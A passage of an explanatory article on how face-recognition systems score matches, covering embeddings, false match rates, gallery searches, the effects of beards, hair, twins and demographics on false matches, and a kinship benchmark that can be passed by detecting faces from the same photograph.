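# Unexplained associations learned by face-recognition systems and how they are investigated

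## How a face-recognition system comes to call two pictures a match

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of photographs of faces, either to decide whether two show the same person or to find one person among many stored pictures. Phones use it to unlock, border agencies to check passports, and police forces to identify people in surveillance footage. Takeo Kanade built the first fully automatic system in 1973. For about four decades afterwards, engineers chose by hand what their programs measured, such as the distances between points on the face or the texture of small patches of skin. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) describes how these methods were replaced in the 2010s by neural networks, which learn what to measure from very many example pictures. Accuracy rose steeply. In a test cited in the paper, which compared border photographs against a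 gallery of 12.4 million faces, the lowest miss rate was 0.13%.

When engineers chose the measurements by hand, they could say what the program had compared, but with a learned system they often cannot. This leads to unexplained associations, which are links between people or pictures that the system's users or makers cannot explain at the time. A link may join two strangers in different cities, two cousins, or a portrait and a snapshot of someone who has turned away from the camera. Some links are errors and some turn out to be right. How they arise depends on what the system calculates and on what its training left unspecified.

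### From photograph to score

Face-recognition products use nearly the same steps. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a lecture from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial algorithms, lists them as detecting and aligning the face, extracting an embedding, comparing embeddings, and applying a threshold.

Given a passport photograph, a detector finds the face and marks a few landmarks on it. The software then shifts, turns and scales the picture so that the eyes, nose and mouth fall in roughly the same places as in every other picture, and crops it around the face. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a training method that many later systems adopted, uses five landmarks and a crop of 112 by 112 pixels. Cropping removes most of the background, but the remaining image can still show part of the hair, the frame of a pair of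 glasses and the direction of the light.

The network then turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the picture in every later step. Deng and colleagues turn a colour crop of 37,632 numbers into an embedding of 512. No number in the embedding has a label such as "width of nose".

Two embeddings count as similar when they point in nearly the same direction. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

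$$\cos\theta=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}=\frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

Here are two invented embeddings of three numbers each: a = (2, 1, 2) and b = (1, 2, 2). Multiplying them position by position and adding the results gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. As vectors, each has length √9 = 3. Dividing 8 by the product of the lengths gives a score of 8/9, or about 0.89, for an angle of about 27 degrees. Vectors pointing the same way score 1, those at right angles score 0, and those pointing in opposite directions score −1.

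Half of that 8 came from the third position. This would explain the match only if somebody knew what the third number stood for, but in a real embedding nobody gave it a meaning, and it need not have a stable one. Rotating all of a system's embeddings together changes every number in every list but leaves every cosine the same. In *Canonical Face Embeddings* (2021), McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues applied this idea to ten networks that differed in training pictures, design or training formula, looking for a rotation that would map one network's embeddings onto another's. At a setting that wrongly accepts one pair of strangers in a hundred, the networks on their own accepted an average of 96% of genuine pairs (two images of the same person). Comparing one network's embeddings with another's gave 91% after a rotation and 95% after a more flexible linear map.

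Networks from different makers can therefore arrange faces in much the same way, so a second product that repeats an odd match is weaker confirmation than it seems. However, this result was measured at a very loose setting, with one wrong acceptance in a hundred. It concerns the general layout of faces and is less informative about the extreme scores on which a search of millions of faces depends.

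The last step turns the score into an answer. The system reports a match if the score lies above a threshold, and the owner of the system, as Grother notes, sets that threshold to carry out a policy. To choose it, testers compare a large number of impostor pairs, meaning pictures of two different people, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. They count how many score above a candidate threshold τ:

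$$\text{FMR}(\tau)=\frac{\text{number of impostor pairs that score above }\tau}{\text{number of all impostor pairs}}$$

This share is the false match rate, or FMR. A higher threshold lowers it but also rejects more genuine pairs. Apple puts the FMR of its Face ID phone lock at about one in a million, and warns that false matches are more likely for twins, for siblings who look alike and for children under 13.

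A score means little without its false match rate (FMR). Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through four commercial algorithms. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave 0.4118, a strong match, because fewer than one impostor pair in two million scores that high on that algorithm. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave a higher number, 0.562, but failed to match the pair, because one impostor pair in 500 scores at least that high on it. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia gave 6803.72, also a strong match. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) had already warned that scores from different algorithms cannot be compared.

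### What training rewards

The network starts with random settings, so its first embeddings are useless. The training program shows it labelled pictures and computes a number called the loss, which is large when the embeddings are badly arranged. It then adjusts the settings to reduce the loss, and repeats this process many thousands of times. Only the loss defines the task for the network, so its exact form matters.

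Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained Google's system on between 100 and 200 million face pictures of about eight million people, with a formula that works on three pictures at a time. The anchor $x^a$ and the positive $x^p$ show the same person, and the negative $x^n$ shows somebody else. Writing $f(x)$ for the embedding of a picture, the triplet loss is

$$L=\sum_i \max\Bigl(0,\;\|f(x_i^a)-f(x_i^p)\|^2-\|f(x_i^a)-f(x_i^n)\|^2+\alpha\Bigr)$$

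The first term is the squared distance between the two pictures of the same person, and the second is the squared distance to the stranger. The stranger must be farther away by at least the margin α, which Schroff and colleagues set to 0.2. If the first term is 0.5 and the second is 0.9, the result is 0.5 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −0.2, which the formula replaces with zero, so the network learns nothing from this triplet. If the second term is 0.6, the result is 0.1, and the network's settings change.

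Most randomly drawn triplets are useless for training, so Schroff and colleagues choose pictures of other people that the network can barely distinguish from the anchor. This concentrates training on pairs of people who currently look alike to the network, and any visible difference between them helps it tell them apart.

Each FaceNet embedding is a vector of 128 numbers with a length of 1. For two such vectors, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so it carries the same information as the cosine. In the paper's opening illustration, a squared distance of 1.1 separates all the example pairs showing the same person from those showing different people. This threshold corresponds to a cosine of 0.45.

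Deng and colleagues avoid triplets. During training they give each person in the collection a direction of their own, a kind of centre for that person's pictures, and ask the network to assign each picture to the right centre. Let $\theta$ be the angle between a picture and the centre of the person it shows, and $\varphi_k$ its angle to the centre of another person $k$. Written in a shorter but equivalent form, the loss for that picture is

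$$\ell=\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{k}e^{\,s\,[\cos\varphi_k-\cos(\theta+m)]}\Bigr)$$

The sum runs over every other person in the collection. Training lowers the average of ℓ over a batch of pictures. The scale s is 64, and the margin m is 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The formula adds m to the angle between the picture and its own centre, which treats the picture as farther from that centre than it is.

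In an invented case with only two people, a picture lies 60 degrees from its own centre and 70 degrees from the other person's. The network already assigns it to the right person, and without the margin the loss would be about 0.00004, leaving almost nothing to correct. With the margin, the formula treats the 60 degrees as 89, and the loss rises to about 20. Training therefore keeps drawing one person's pictures together long after the network can tell that person from everyone else. Deng and colleagues report that the angle between a picture and its centre starts near 90 degrees and ends near 30. They then discard the centres and keep the part of the network that makes embeddings, which also works on people who were never in the collection. ArcFace dates from 2018, but losses of this type are still in use. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that margin losses like it dominated the best results.

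Both formulas take pictures, each labelled with the person it shows. Neither contains a term for eyes, bones or skin. Schroff and colleagues stress that their method learns directly from the pixels, without engineered features. This is the source of its strength, but it also means that nobody specifies which cues the system may use.

One woman in the training collection might wear the same red-framed glasses in every picture, while another with similar features wears none. A network that responds to the frames brings the first woman's pictures closer together and moves them away from the second woman's, which lowers the triplet loss just as responding to the shape of the nose would. In ArcFace, responding to the frames shrinks the angle between the first woman's pictures and the centre for her identity. A hairstyle can have the same effect, as can the lamp and lens of a studio that takes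 all of a politician's official portraits. The response to red frames remains after training, so two strangers who both wear them may score somewhat higher than they otherwise would.

The effects of the glasses and the photographer are inferred from the formulas, whereas researchers have measured the effects of hair and beards. Training with the same formulas also discourages reliance on such cues. Once the woman appears without her glasses, a network that relies on them places her pictures too far apart, and the loss rises. Schroff and colleagues expect a large labelled collection to teach the network to ignore pose and lighting in this way. It can do so only where the cue and the person don't always appear together. If all of someone's pictures come from one event or one decade, nothing in those pictures trains the network to separate the face from the occasion.

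The labels can also be wrong. The largest public collections come from the web, and Kim and colleagues point out that software assigned many of the names by clustering pictures that an earlier program found similar. If two look-alikes were put under one name, the loss penalises the new network for telling them apart, so it learns to treat them as one person. The makers of these collections clean them, sometimes over several rounds, but errors remain.

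Kim and colleagues describe the result as an amalgam of all visible cues, including scars, expression and age. They say it is hard to tell which attribute contributed to a match. Experiments are needed to find out what can be recovered from an embedding.

### Comparing two pictures and searching a gallery

A passport gate compares one pair of pictures, the traveller's live image and the photograph in the document, and determines whether they match. In a search, the system instead compares one image with every face in a gallery, and each comparison is another opportunity for a false match, which is an impostor pair that scores above the threshold.

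Suppose a gallery holds one picture each of a million people, and the person in the search image is not among them. With a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, which would seem extremely strict for a phone, each search produces one false match on average (1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1).

An average of one does not mean one every time. Some searches return nobody and others return two or three people. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, from 2022, gives the chance that a search of N faces produces at least one false match as

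$$\text{FPIR}=1-(1-\text{FMR})^N$$

where FPIR stands for false positive identification rate. For the million faces this comes to about 63%. The table applies the formula to other gallery sizes, always at an FMR of one in a million.

| Faces in the gallery | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 12,000,000 | 12 | over 99.99% |

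The formula assumes that comparisons are independent and equally likely to produce a false match. This is not true of real galleries, which contain relatives and people of the same age and origin as the person in the search image. The formula can also predict too many false matches. According to NIST, most search algorithms compare the image with each face in turn, but a significant minority do not. Some of these adjust their scores so that a larger gallery produces no more false matches, and only a trial with real searches can measure their false-match rate.

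Many investigators' systems do not apply the threshold assumed so far. Grother contrasts a search that returns only candidates above the threshold with one that returns a fixed number of faces, eight in his example, whatever their scores. Garvie (2023), writing for defence lawyers, says police searches produce a candidate list, typically ranked with the closest face first. Such a list always puts someone first, even when the right person is absent, so Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in that situation at 100%. Human reviewers have to reject all the wrong candidates themselves.

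A threshold gives only partial protection if the user can change it. In Grother's example, based on the company Clearview AI, a search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing. When the operator lowers the threshold to 42, the same search returns two leads, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8.

In 2024 police in Florida wrongly arrested Robert Dillon for a crime attempted some 300 miles from his home. A face-recognition search with an image from surveillance footage had returned him as a "93 percent match", according to Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025). Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* counts him as the fifteenth person wrongfully arrested after such a match. The 93% is a similarity score, not the probability that the police had the right man. Calculating that probability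 would also require knowing how often genuine pairs and impostor pairs reach the score, how many faces the system searched, and how likely the culprit was to be in the gallery.

Later evidence may also depend on the match, even if it appears independent. A mistaken search picks out the innocent person who most resembles the culprit, and a witness who then sees that person in a line-up beside less similar faces will tend to choose them too. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, an account by the campaign group ACLU of Georgia, attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to such line-ups.

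In *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) suspect that a particular stranger ranks first because of incidental likenesses between two pictures, such as the same expression, a beard or similar lighting. If so, the stranger's other pictures should lack the likeness and rank much lower. They tested this on collections with several pictures of each person, including a large set of police-style portraits. They ran each search twice, with and without the right person's other pictures in the gallery, and noted the ranks of the top-ranked person's remaining pictures. In one group, with good search images, when the second-ranked picture also showed the top-ranked person, the probability that the right person was in the gallery was about 85%.

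The pattern fits their suspicion, since it shows that a false first place often depends more on one picture of a person than on the person's looks in general. It does not show that the beard or the light was the cause. The 85% also depends on the study's design, in which the right person was present in exactly half of the searches, and no police force knows that proportion for its own cases.

### Three kinds of unexplained association

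People who call a match inexplicable may mean quite different things by it, and the differences affect what an investigation should look for.

The most common case is a false match between unrelated people. False matches need no special cause, because a large enough gallery will produce them at a rate the system's owner accepted when choosing the threshold. This does not explain why the system matched these two people in particular, which may be due to their faces or to the photographs.

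A correct match can be just as hard to explain. Grother placed his own 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with later, more difficult photographs. In his 2023 trial, with 15 algorithms, the portrait still ranked first with a high score when his head was turned by 60 degrees or he wore sunglasses in the search photograph. In the 2026 edition, with ten algorithms, it also ranked first with a high score when he searched with a full profile from 2014. A profile hides half of what the portrait shows, and the records of such a test do not identify which details produced the match. It is therefore unclear what the system used and whether that would work for other people. Some searches also failed, and for one photograph the portrait was not among the first 50 candidates.

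High scores can also come from real ties between different people, most obviously kinship. Relatives share genes that shape the face, so two sisters may score high because they are related, but a system meant to establish identity must still count that as a false match. Identical twins are the extreme case, and by Grother's figures they make up about 0.7% of people in the United States. The link between kinship and scores is statistical, so relatives may score higher than strangers on average even if most pairs of relatives stay below the threshold, and one high score does not prove that two people are related.

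A stranger, a twin and the same person in profile can all produce the same score, so telling them apart requires outside knowledge of who the people are. That knowledge can also be wrong. Grother lists several causes of high scores between supposedly different people in a gallery of 12 million police photographs, including twins, siblings and the same person being on file under two identities.

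## Why different people's faces can score as the same person

A false match rate (FMR) is an average over many pairs of different people, called impostor pairs, and some pairs are much more likely than others to pass the threshold. To find out which, researchers group the pairs by a visible or recorded trait, such as a beard or a date of birth, and compare the groups' FMRs.

### Beards

Ozturk, Bezold and colleagues (2023), in *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias*, measured how facial hair affects face recognition. They outlined the beards in 2,550 portraits by hand and used the outlines to train a separate network to mark the beard in any picture. Beards have vague edges. When two people outlined the beards in the same 200 photographs, their outlines overlapped on only 78% of their combined area. Ozturk and colleagues counted a man as clean-shaven if the network marked less than 0.1%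 of the picture as beard, and as heavily bearded if it marked at least 15%.

The photographs came from a version of MORPH, a collection of police-style, front-facing portraits against a grey background, with 35,276 pictures of 8,835 Caucasian men and 56,245 pictures of 8,839 African-American men. Pose, expression and lighting vary little, so there are fewer other possible explanations for a high score. Two trained networks, ArcFace and AdaFace, compared the pictures and produced similar results. AdaFace is a 2022 method that gives pictures different weight in training according to their quality.

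Ozturk and colleagues set separate match thresholds for African-American and Caucasian men, so that in each group one in 10,000 pairs of photos of different men falsely matched. When both men were heavily bearded, the false match rate was 4.23 in 10,000 among African-Americans and 9.47 in 10,000 among Caucasians. When one man was clean-shaven and the other's beard filled at least a tenth of the picture, the rates were only 0.32 and 0.39 in 10,000, respectively.

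They also tried setting a separate threshold for each kind of pair as a remedy. They divided the men at random into two halves, chose the thresholds on the first half, and applied them to the second. The table gives the average FMR per 10,000 pairs over five such divisions.

| Kind of pair | African-American, one threshold | African-American, adjusted | Caucasian, one threshold | Caucasian, adjusted |
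|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean-shaven | 2.55 | 0.97 | 1.28 | 1.03 |
| One clean-shaven, one bearded | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.39 | 1.01 |
| Both heavily bearded | 3.61 | 0.96 | 10.01 | 1.21 |

With one threshold, the highest false match rate was 10.7 times the lowest for African-American men and 25.9 times the lowest for Caucasian men. The adjusted thresholds cut these ratios to 1.8 and 1.3. The 1.8 is less reliable because there were few pairs of heavily bearded African-American men. In two of the five divisions, no such pairs matched falsely, so the ratio comes from the other three.

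Among African-Americans, two clean-shaven men are also almost eight times as likely to match as a clean-shaven man and a bearded one. Among Caucasians, they are about three times as likely. So similarity in facial hair raises the score, even when the similarity is that both men have none. The same pattern appears when both pictures show the same man. Two pictures of the same Caucasian man score 0.74 on average if he has a large beard in both, and 0.67 if he is clean-shaven in one and has a large beard in the other.

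Beards could raise the similarity score between photos of two different men by giving both photos a similar texture and by covering the chin and jaw, where the men might differ. The false match rates do not distinguish between these two effects.

Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification*, turned the pattern into a test called Hadrian. Each of its 3,000 genuine pairs shows the same man clean-shaven in one photograph and with a full beard in the other, and each of its 3,000 impostor pairs shows two different men with full beards. Fifteen networks, trained using five methods and three image collections, classified 92.6% of the pairs correctly on average. They averaged 99.8% on *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a standard test made from web photographs. To check whether Hadrian's police-style portraits caused the drop, Wu and colleagues drew pairs from the same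 source without regard to beards, and every network scored above 99.7% on those. In one set of five networks, beards reduced accuracy more for Caucasian men (to 86% to 88%) than for African-American men (to 96% to 98%), which agrees with the larger effect that Ozturk and colleagues found among Caucasian men. However, these percentages count both false matches and missed genuine pairs as errors.

### Scalp hair and the gap between women and men

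Women's pictures produce more false matches than men's, as NIST found across many algorithms in its 2019 tests. But Albiero, Zhang and colleagues note in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) that NIST said it had not analyzed cause and effect.

Many people suspect that face recognition is less accurate for women because the training collections contain fewer of them. Albiero and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which members of their team trained networks on collections where 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the people were women. Training on equal numbers of women and men did not produce equal accuracy, and the gap was smallest when 75% of the people were women.

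Albiero and colleagues then looked at the test pictures, in which women's hair more often covers the ears and the sides of the face, leaving less of the face visible to the network. To even this out, they blanked the area outside the region where women's faces usually appear, and paired each woman's picture with the man's picture whose visible face overlapped it most. In the police-style portraits, pairs of pictures of the same woman then scored as well as men's or slightly better, but women's false match rate (FMR) stayed higher than men's.

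They suggest that women's faces differ less from one another in size and shape. When they grouped embeddings by distance, women's embeddings merged into clusters sooner than men's. This is weak support because the clustering uses the same distances that produce the scores, so it describes the gap again without showing that the faces themselves are more alike.

In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) offer another explanation, that men look less alike because they differ in baldness and beards. A bald man and a man with hair score lower on average than two bald men or two men with hair. Hardly any of the women in MORPH are bald and none have beards, so pairs of different women mostly lack these differences. Albiero and colleagues had not balanced their pictures for beards.

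To test the idea, Bhatta and colleagues removed all pictures of bald or bearded people. For each remaining picture of a woman they looked for the picture of a man whose hair covered most nearly the same part of the crop, and kept the two only if the shared part made up at least 80% of the combined hair area. They measured the gap before and after with a quantity called d-prime, which is the distance between the average impostor scores of women and men in units of the scores' typical spread:

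$$d'=\frac{|\mu_w-\mu_m|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_w^2+\sigma_m^2)/2}}$$

Here μ is the average score of a group's impostor pairs and σ is the standard deviation of those scores. With ArcFace, balancing the hair reduced d-prime for African-Americans from 0.509 to 0.129, a drop of 75%. Across six comparisons (two networks, each with three sets of pictures), the drop ranged from 24% to 89%. One of the two networks was trained on equal numbers of women and men, and it also showed the gap.

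A d-prime of 0.509 means that the women's scores are, on average, about half a standard deviation higher than the men's. False matches come from the far end of the distribution, where even a small shift can greatly change their number. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that gave men an FMR of 1 in 10,000 would give women an FMR of 6.6 in 10,000. With a d-prime of 0.129, the women's FMR would be 1.7 in 10,000. Bhatta and colleagues describe the 75% drop in d-prime as a reduction of the gap in FMR, but d-prime mainly compares the centres of the two distributions. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so the reduction in false matches may be larger or smaller than 75%.

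Balancing also shrank the collection to 2,127 pictures each of African-American women and men, and 684 each of Caucasian women and men. A small sample can produce a small gap by chance, so Bhatta and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size. For African-Americans with ArcFace, d-prime averaged 0.503 in these subsets, with a standard deviation of 0.019, so chance is a very poor explanation for the balanced value of 0.129. The case against chance is much weaker for Caucasians in MORPH, where the balanced value of 0.185 is less than two standard deviations below the random average of 0.235.

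Hair therefore accounts for much of the gap in some groups and for little of it in others. Results on Eclipse, a second test set by Wu and colleagues, also suggest that beards explain only part of the gap. Eclipse contains overexposed and underexposed pictures, and all the men in it are clean-shaven. One ArcFace network was right for 95% of the pairs of African-American men and 94% of the pairs of Caucasian men, but for only 73% of the pairs of African-American women and 65% of the pairs of Caucasian women.

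Eclipse exaggerates such differences because Wu and colleagues filled it with the pairs that were hardest for a network. They had about seven times as many pictures of Caucasian women as of Caucasian men to choose from, and a larger pool contains more extreme pairs. But for African-Americans, the gap was still more than 20 percentage points even though the women's pool was only a third larger than the men's. Scalp hair and makeup may have contributed, since Wu and colleagues did not balance either.

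### Look-alikes and twins

Shaving off a beard removes its effect on the score, but some people's faces are themselves alike. The Canadian photographer François Brunelle has spent years finding and photographing unrelated people who look strikingly similar. Joshi, Rigau and colleagues studied 32 of his pairs in *Look-alike humans identified by facial recognition algorithms show genetic similarities* (2022). According to Biometric Update's *Some people really do have doppelgangers*, they ran the portraits through MatConvNet and algorithms from Herta Security and Microsoft. All three algorithms rated 16 of the pairs as similar, and the team classed nine of these as "ultra" look-alikes.

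Joshi and colleagues report that the look-alikes have similar genotypes, meaning they share many DNA variants. They differ in DNA methylation, the chemical marks that influence which genes are active, and in their microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body. These findings fit the idea that strangers can inherit similar faces by coincidence and that a network can detect the likeness.

The evidence is thin, though. Sixteen pairs are very few for a genetic comparison, and Biometric Update notes that 13 of them were of European ancestry, while the other three came from three different groups. People with ancestors from the same region share more variants, so part of the genetic likeness within a pair may reflect shared ancestry rather than the face. Brunelle also chose the pairs for their likeness, so the study can't show how many of the false matches in an ordinary gallery involve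 people with similar genes. The three algorithms agreed on a match for only half of the pairs he had picked by eye.

Identical twins are a harder test because they share nearly all their DNA. *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change* reports that between 2011 and 2014, researchers who tried commercial systems concluded that face recognition could not tell twins apart. Those systems relied on hand-chosen features or simple statistical summaries of the picture. The paper also reports that a deep network has since surpassed people at telling twins apart when the viewpoint changes.

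Wu and colleagues built a test called ND-Twins from photographs that researchers took in 2009 and 2010 at the Twins Days festival in Twinsburg, Ohio. The 15 networks they tested averaged 71.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The ArcFace method reached 84.7% when trained on the Glint360K collection but 68.6% when trained on MS1MV2, so two networks built with the same method can disagree about whether two twins are one person.

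The 71.6% comes from deliberately difficult pairs of pictures, so it doesn't show how often a phone or a border gate would get twins right. Wu and colleagues first chose pairs only by how hard they were for a network, and no network did better than guessing on them. They then restricted the pairs by head pose and by whether the pictures were taken indoors or outdoors, but still chose the hardest of those left. The genuine pairs, which show the same twin twice, were also difficult because they combined a frontal view with a half-turned head, or an indoor picture with an outdoor one. Many of the networks' errors may therefore be failures to recognise the same twin in both pictures.

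### Age, sex and ancestry

Two strangers of the same sex, similar age and similar ancestry tend to look more alike than two people picked at random from the whole population. This raises the false match rate (FMR) within every such group, but by different amounts. An older NIST report found higher false positive rates for some groups in most of the search algorithms it tested. The Security Industry Association, which represents the companies that sell such systems, stresses in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that the report also named six suppliers whose algorithms showed no detectable difference, and that more accurate algorithms generally had smaller differences.

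Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports clear gains between the algorithms that the company Cognitec sent to NIST in 2018 and 2024. It compares them on the group with the most false matches, West African women aged 65 and over. Sex, age and ancestry all contribute to this group's false matches.

A network can have a higher FMR for one group than for another even if it tells members of both groups apart equally well. When Ozturk and colleagues applied the same threshold to both groups of men in MORPH, African-American men had more false matches than Caucasian men but fewer missed genuine pairs, because their scores were higher both for pairs of the same person and for pairs of different people. If each group had its own threshold, set where the two error rates were equal, the error rate would be about 5 in 100,000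 for both. The network therefore told men apart about equally well within each group, and the difference in false matches came from using one threshold for both.

Police in the United Kingdom use a face-recognition system to search about 19 million pictures of people taken into custody. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the system's algorithm, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5, and described the evaluation in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, reports in its *Summary* (2025) of the test that, at the setting police use, the algorithm has an over 99% chance of finding a person who is in the gallery. It also reports that, in a limited set of circumstances, the algorithm is more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in its results.

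The summary gives no rates by group, but the news site DIGIT reports them. When the person searched for was not in the gallery, the system still returned somebody in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The newspaper Morning Star says that these figures apply at the system's lower setting, and that the rate for Black women was particularly high.

These percentages are false positive identification rates (FPIRs), so they depend on who is in the gallery of stored pictures as well as on the algorithm. Someone whose age group and ancestry are common in the gallery is compared with more people who resemble them. The rates therefore do not measure how much of the difference comes from how the network arranges faces.

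The findings also concern ageing software. In *Police*, the minister Jones (2026) dates the first findings to March 2024, and Biometric Update reports that Cognitec had reached version 5.9 by 2025. The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm from the company Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of its test reports that this algorithm has settings with high accuracy and no significant demographic variation.

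The phrase "no significant variation" can mislead, because strict settings leave few errors to compare. In an earlier National Physical Laboratory test of NEC's NeoFace, Black people had significantly more false positives at thresholds of 0.58 and below, according to the trade outlet ID Tech. There was only one false positive in the whole test at 0.62, and there were none at 0.64. A test with no errors cannot show whether errors would fall equally on everyone, so it does not support ID Tech's conclusion that the highest setting completely eliminates the possibility of bias. In the bell-curve example above, with a d-prime of 0.509, women's FMR is 3.5 times men's when the men's rate is 1 in 100, and 11 times when it is 1 in a million. A stricter threshold lowers the false match rate for everyone, but the ratio between the groups may grow.

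It also returns fewer candidates, which some users do not want. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully pressed to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

### From a group to a single pair

Suppose a search falsely matches two heavily bearded Caucasian men. Given the table above, their beards are an obvious possible cause, and a rough calculation shows how likely it is. Heavily bearded pairs produce 10.01 false matches per 10,000, compared with 1.28 for clean-shaven pairs. If beards caused the whole difference, they would account for 8.73 of the 10.01 false matches, or 87%. For African-American men, the same calculation gives only 29%, because their clean-shaven pairs already produce 2.55 false matches per 10,000.

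Even the 87% figure describes only the group as a whole. Some of the false matches between bearded men would have occurred even if both men had shaved, and the rates do not show which ones. Two men may also have both beards and similar noses, when neither feature alone would have pushed their similarity score past the threshold.

The 87% figure also depends on the assumption that bearded and clean-shaven men differ in nothing else that affects the score. Ozturk and colleagues sorted each group's pictures by beard without balancing them for age, and men with full beards may be closer to one another in age than men in general. Age would then explain part of the apparent effect of beards. The adjusted thresholds would still work equally well, because they depend only on which pairs score high, not on why, so their success doesn't prove that beards cause the high scores. Editing the beard out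 of one picture and scoring the pair again tests the cause more directly for that pair, although editing introduces other problems.

Some apparent false matches are correct. If a collection lists one man under two names, every comparison between his two sets of pictures counts as an impostor pair, and most of these pairs will score as high as genuine pairs. These labeling mistakes matter most at strict thresholds. Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021), in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, count about 622 million impostor pairs among the Caucasian men in MORPH. At a false match rate of one in a million, about 622 of them would match. A single man with ten pictures under each of two names could add 100 matches that look like errors by the network.

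Researchers try to remove these cases before they measure anything. Qiu and colleagues removed mislabelled pictures and twins from MORPH, so their results describe a collection with fewer natural look-alikes than a police gallery has. For Hadrian, Wu and colleagues automatically excluded impostor pairs with a similarity score above 0.7, in case the labels were wrong, and later removed another 44 pairs by hand because of wrong identities. The automatic rule is prudent for a test set, but the score alone doesn't show whether a label is wrong, so the rule would also discard two real strangers with a score of 0.75. Such pairs are the most interesting ones for anyone who wants to understand false matches.

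### Where networks and people disagree about likeness

Some false matches look reasonable to a person, and others look absurd. *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways* (Hancock, Somai and Mileva, 2020) compared people's judgements with those of six commercial systems, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, in the summer of 2019. The study used four sets of picture pairs that people find difficult, such as male models in different photo shoots and women with and without heavy makeup. People were correct about 70% of the time, while the best system made six errors in 700 trials.

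Hancock and colleagues also tested whether the same pairs were difficult for people and systems. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings of the pairs are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Between systems and people, the correlation averaged 0.41 for genuine pairs and 0.27 for impostor pairs. Between one system and another, it was 0.72 for genuine pairs and 0.57 for impostor pairs, so the systems' rankings were more similar to each other than to people's.

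The figure for impostor pairs may be low partly because the experimenters chose strangers who resembled each other in features such as age and hair colour. Every pair therefore already looked fairly similar to human viewers, which left less room for agreement about how to rank them. But *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports a similar pattern among 177 people and ten networks that rated pairs of faces. People and networks agreed modestly about pairs that showed the same person, with an average correlation of 0.27, and disagreed strikingly about pairs that showed different people.

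Sex and ancestry, which people notice at once, seem to affect the systems' decisions less. Hancock and colleagues altered photographs to make people appear to be the other sex, then compared each with an unaltered photograph of the same person. Five of the six systems still matched at least 88% of the faces. When the change made white people look Black, the systems accepted from none to 76% of the faces, depending on the system and the sex of the person. The system that did best on the ordinary tests accepted the most altered faces overall.

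Hancock and colleagues hesitate to call these answers wrong because the altered picture preserves how the person's face differs from the average. The result does not show that networks ignore sex altogether. Qiu and colleagues used software to guess the sex of each person in MORPH and examined impostor pairs with the same recorded sex. With ArcFace, pairs that the software labeled as different sexes scored only 0.002 to 0.011 lower than the average impostor pair. A difference that small can move a borderline pair across the threshold, but it would rarely separate two pictures that otherwise match well.

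These findings bear on the human check that police forces rely on. In the British system, trained operators look at every candidate before an investigator acts on it. They can easily reject a stranger who scores as similar but doesn't look it, for instance because he is plainly thirty years too old. A true look-alike is harder to reject, because the resemblance that led to the high score also misleads the person. In the tests by Hancock and colleagues, people wrongly accepted between 20% and 36% of the impostor pairs, depending on the set. Trained operators may do better, since these were ordinary volunteers judging pairs chosen to be difficult, but a search of 19 million faces also selects its top candidates for their similarity.

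## Links that come from the photograph instead of the face

Two pictures can also score high because they were taken under similar conditions. A face crop retains the photograph's lighting, blur, colour balance and camera noise, and two crops from one photograph share most of these. The clearest evidence of how well a network can perform using such traces comes from kinship verification, the task of deciding from two face pictures whether the people are close relatives.

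### A kinship test passed without any knowledge of kinship

Researchers compare kinship methods on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of picture pairs. Typically half of the pairs show relatives and half show unrelated people, so guessing is right 50% of the time. An easy way to collect parent-child pairs is to crop both faces from one family photograph. The unrelated pairs then match a parent from one photograph with someone else's child from another. A program can do well on such a benchmark by checking whether two faces come from the same photograph, which is much easier than checking whether two people are related.

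Dawson, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *From Same Photo*, measured how well this shortcut works. They trained a classifier only to detect whether two faces came from the same photograph. To keep family likeness out of the training, they used 125 search phrases to find web photos of groups unlikely to be related, such as business meetings and sports teams. They kept 24,827 group photos with at least two usable faces, which gave 914,517 pairs from the same photograph. To make pairs from different photographs, they replaced one face in a pair with a face from another group photo.

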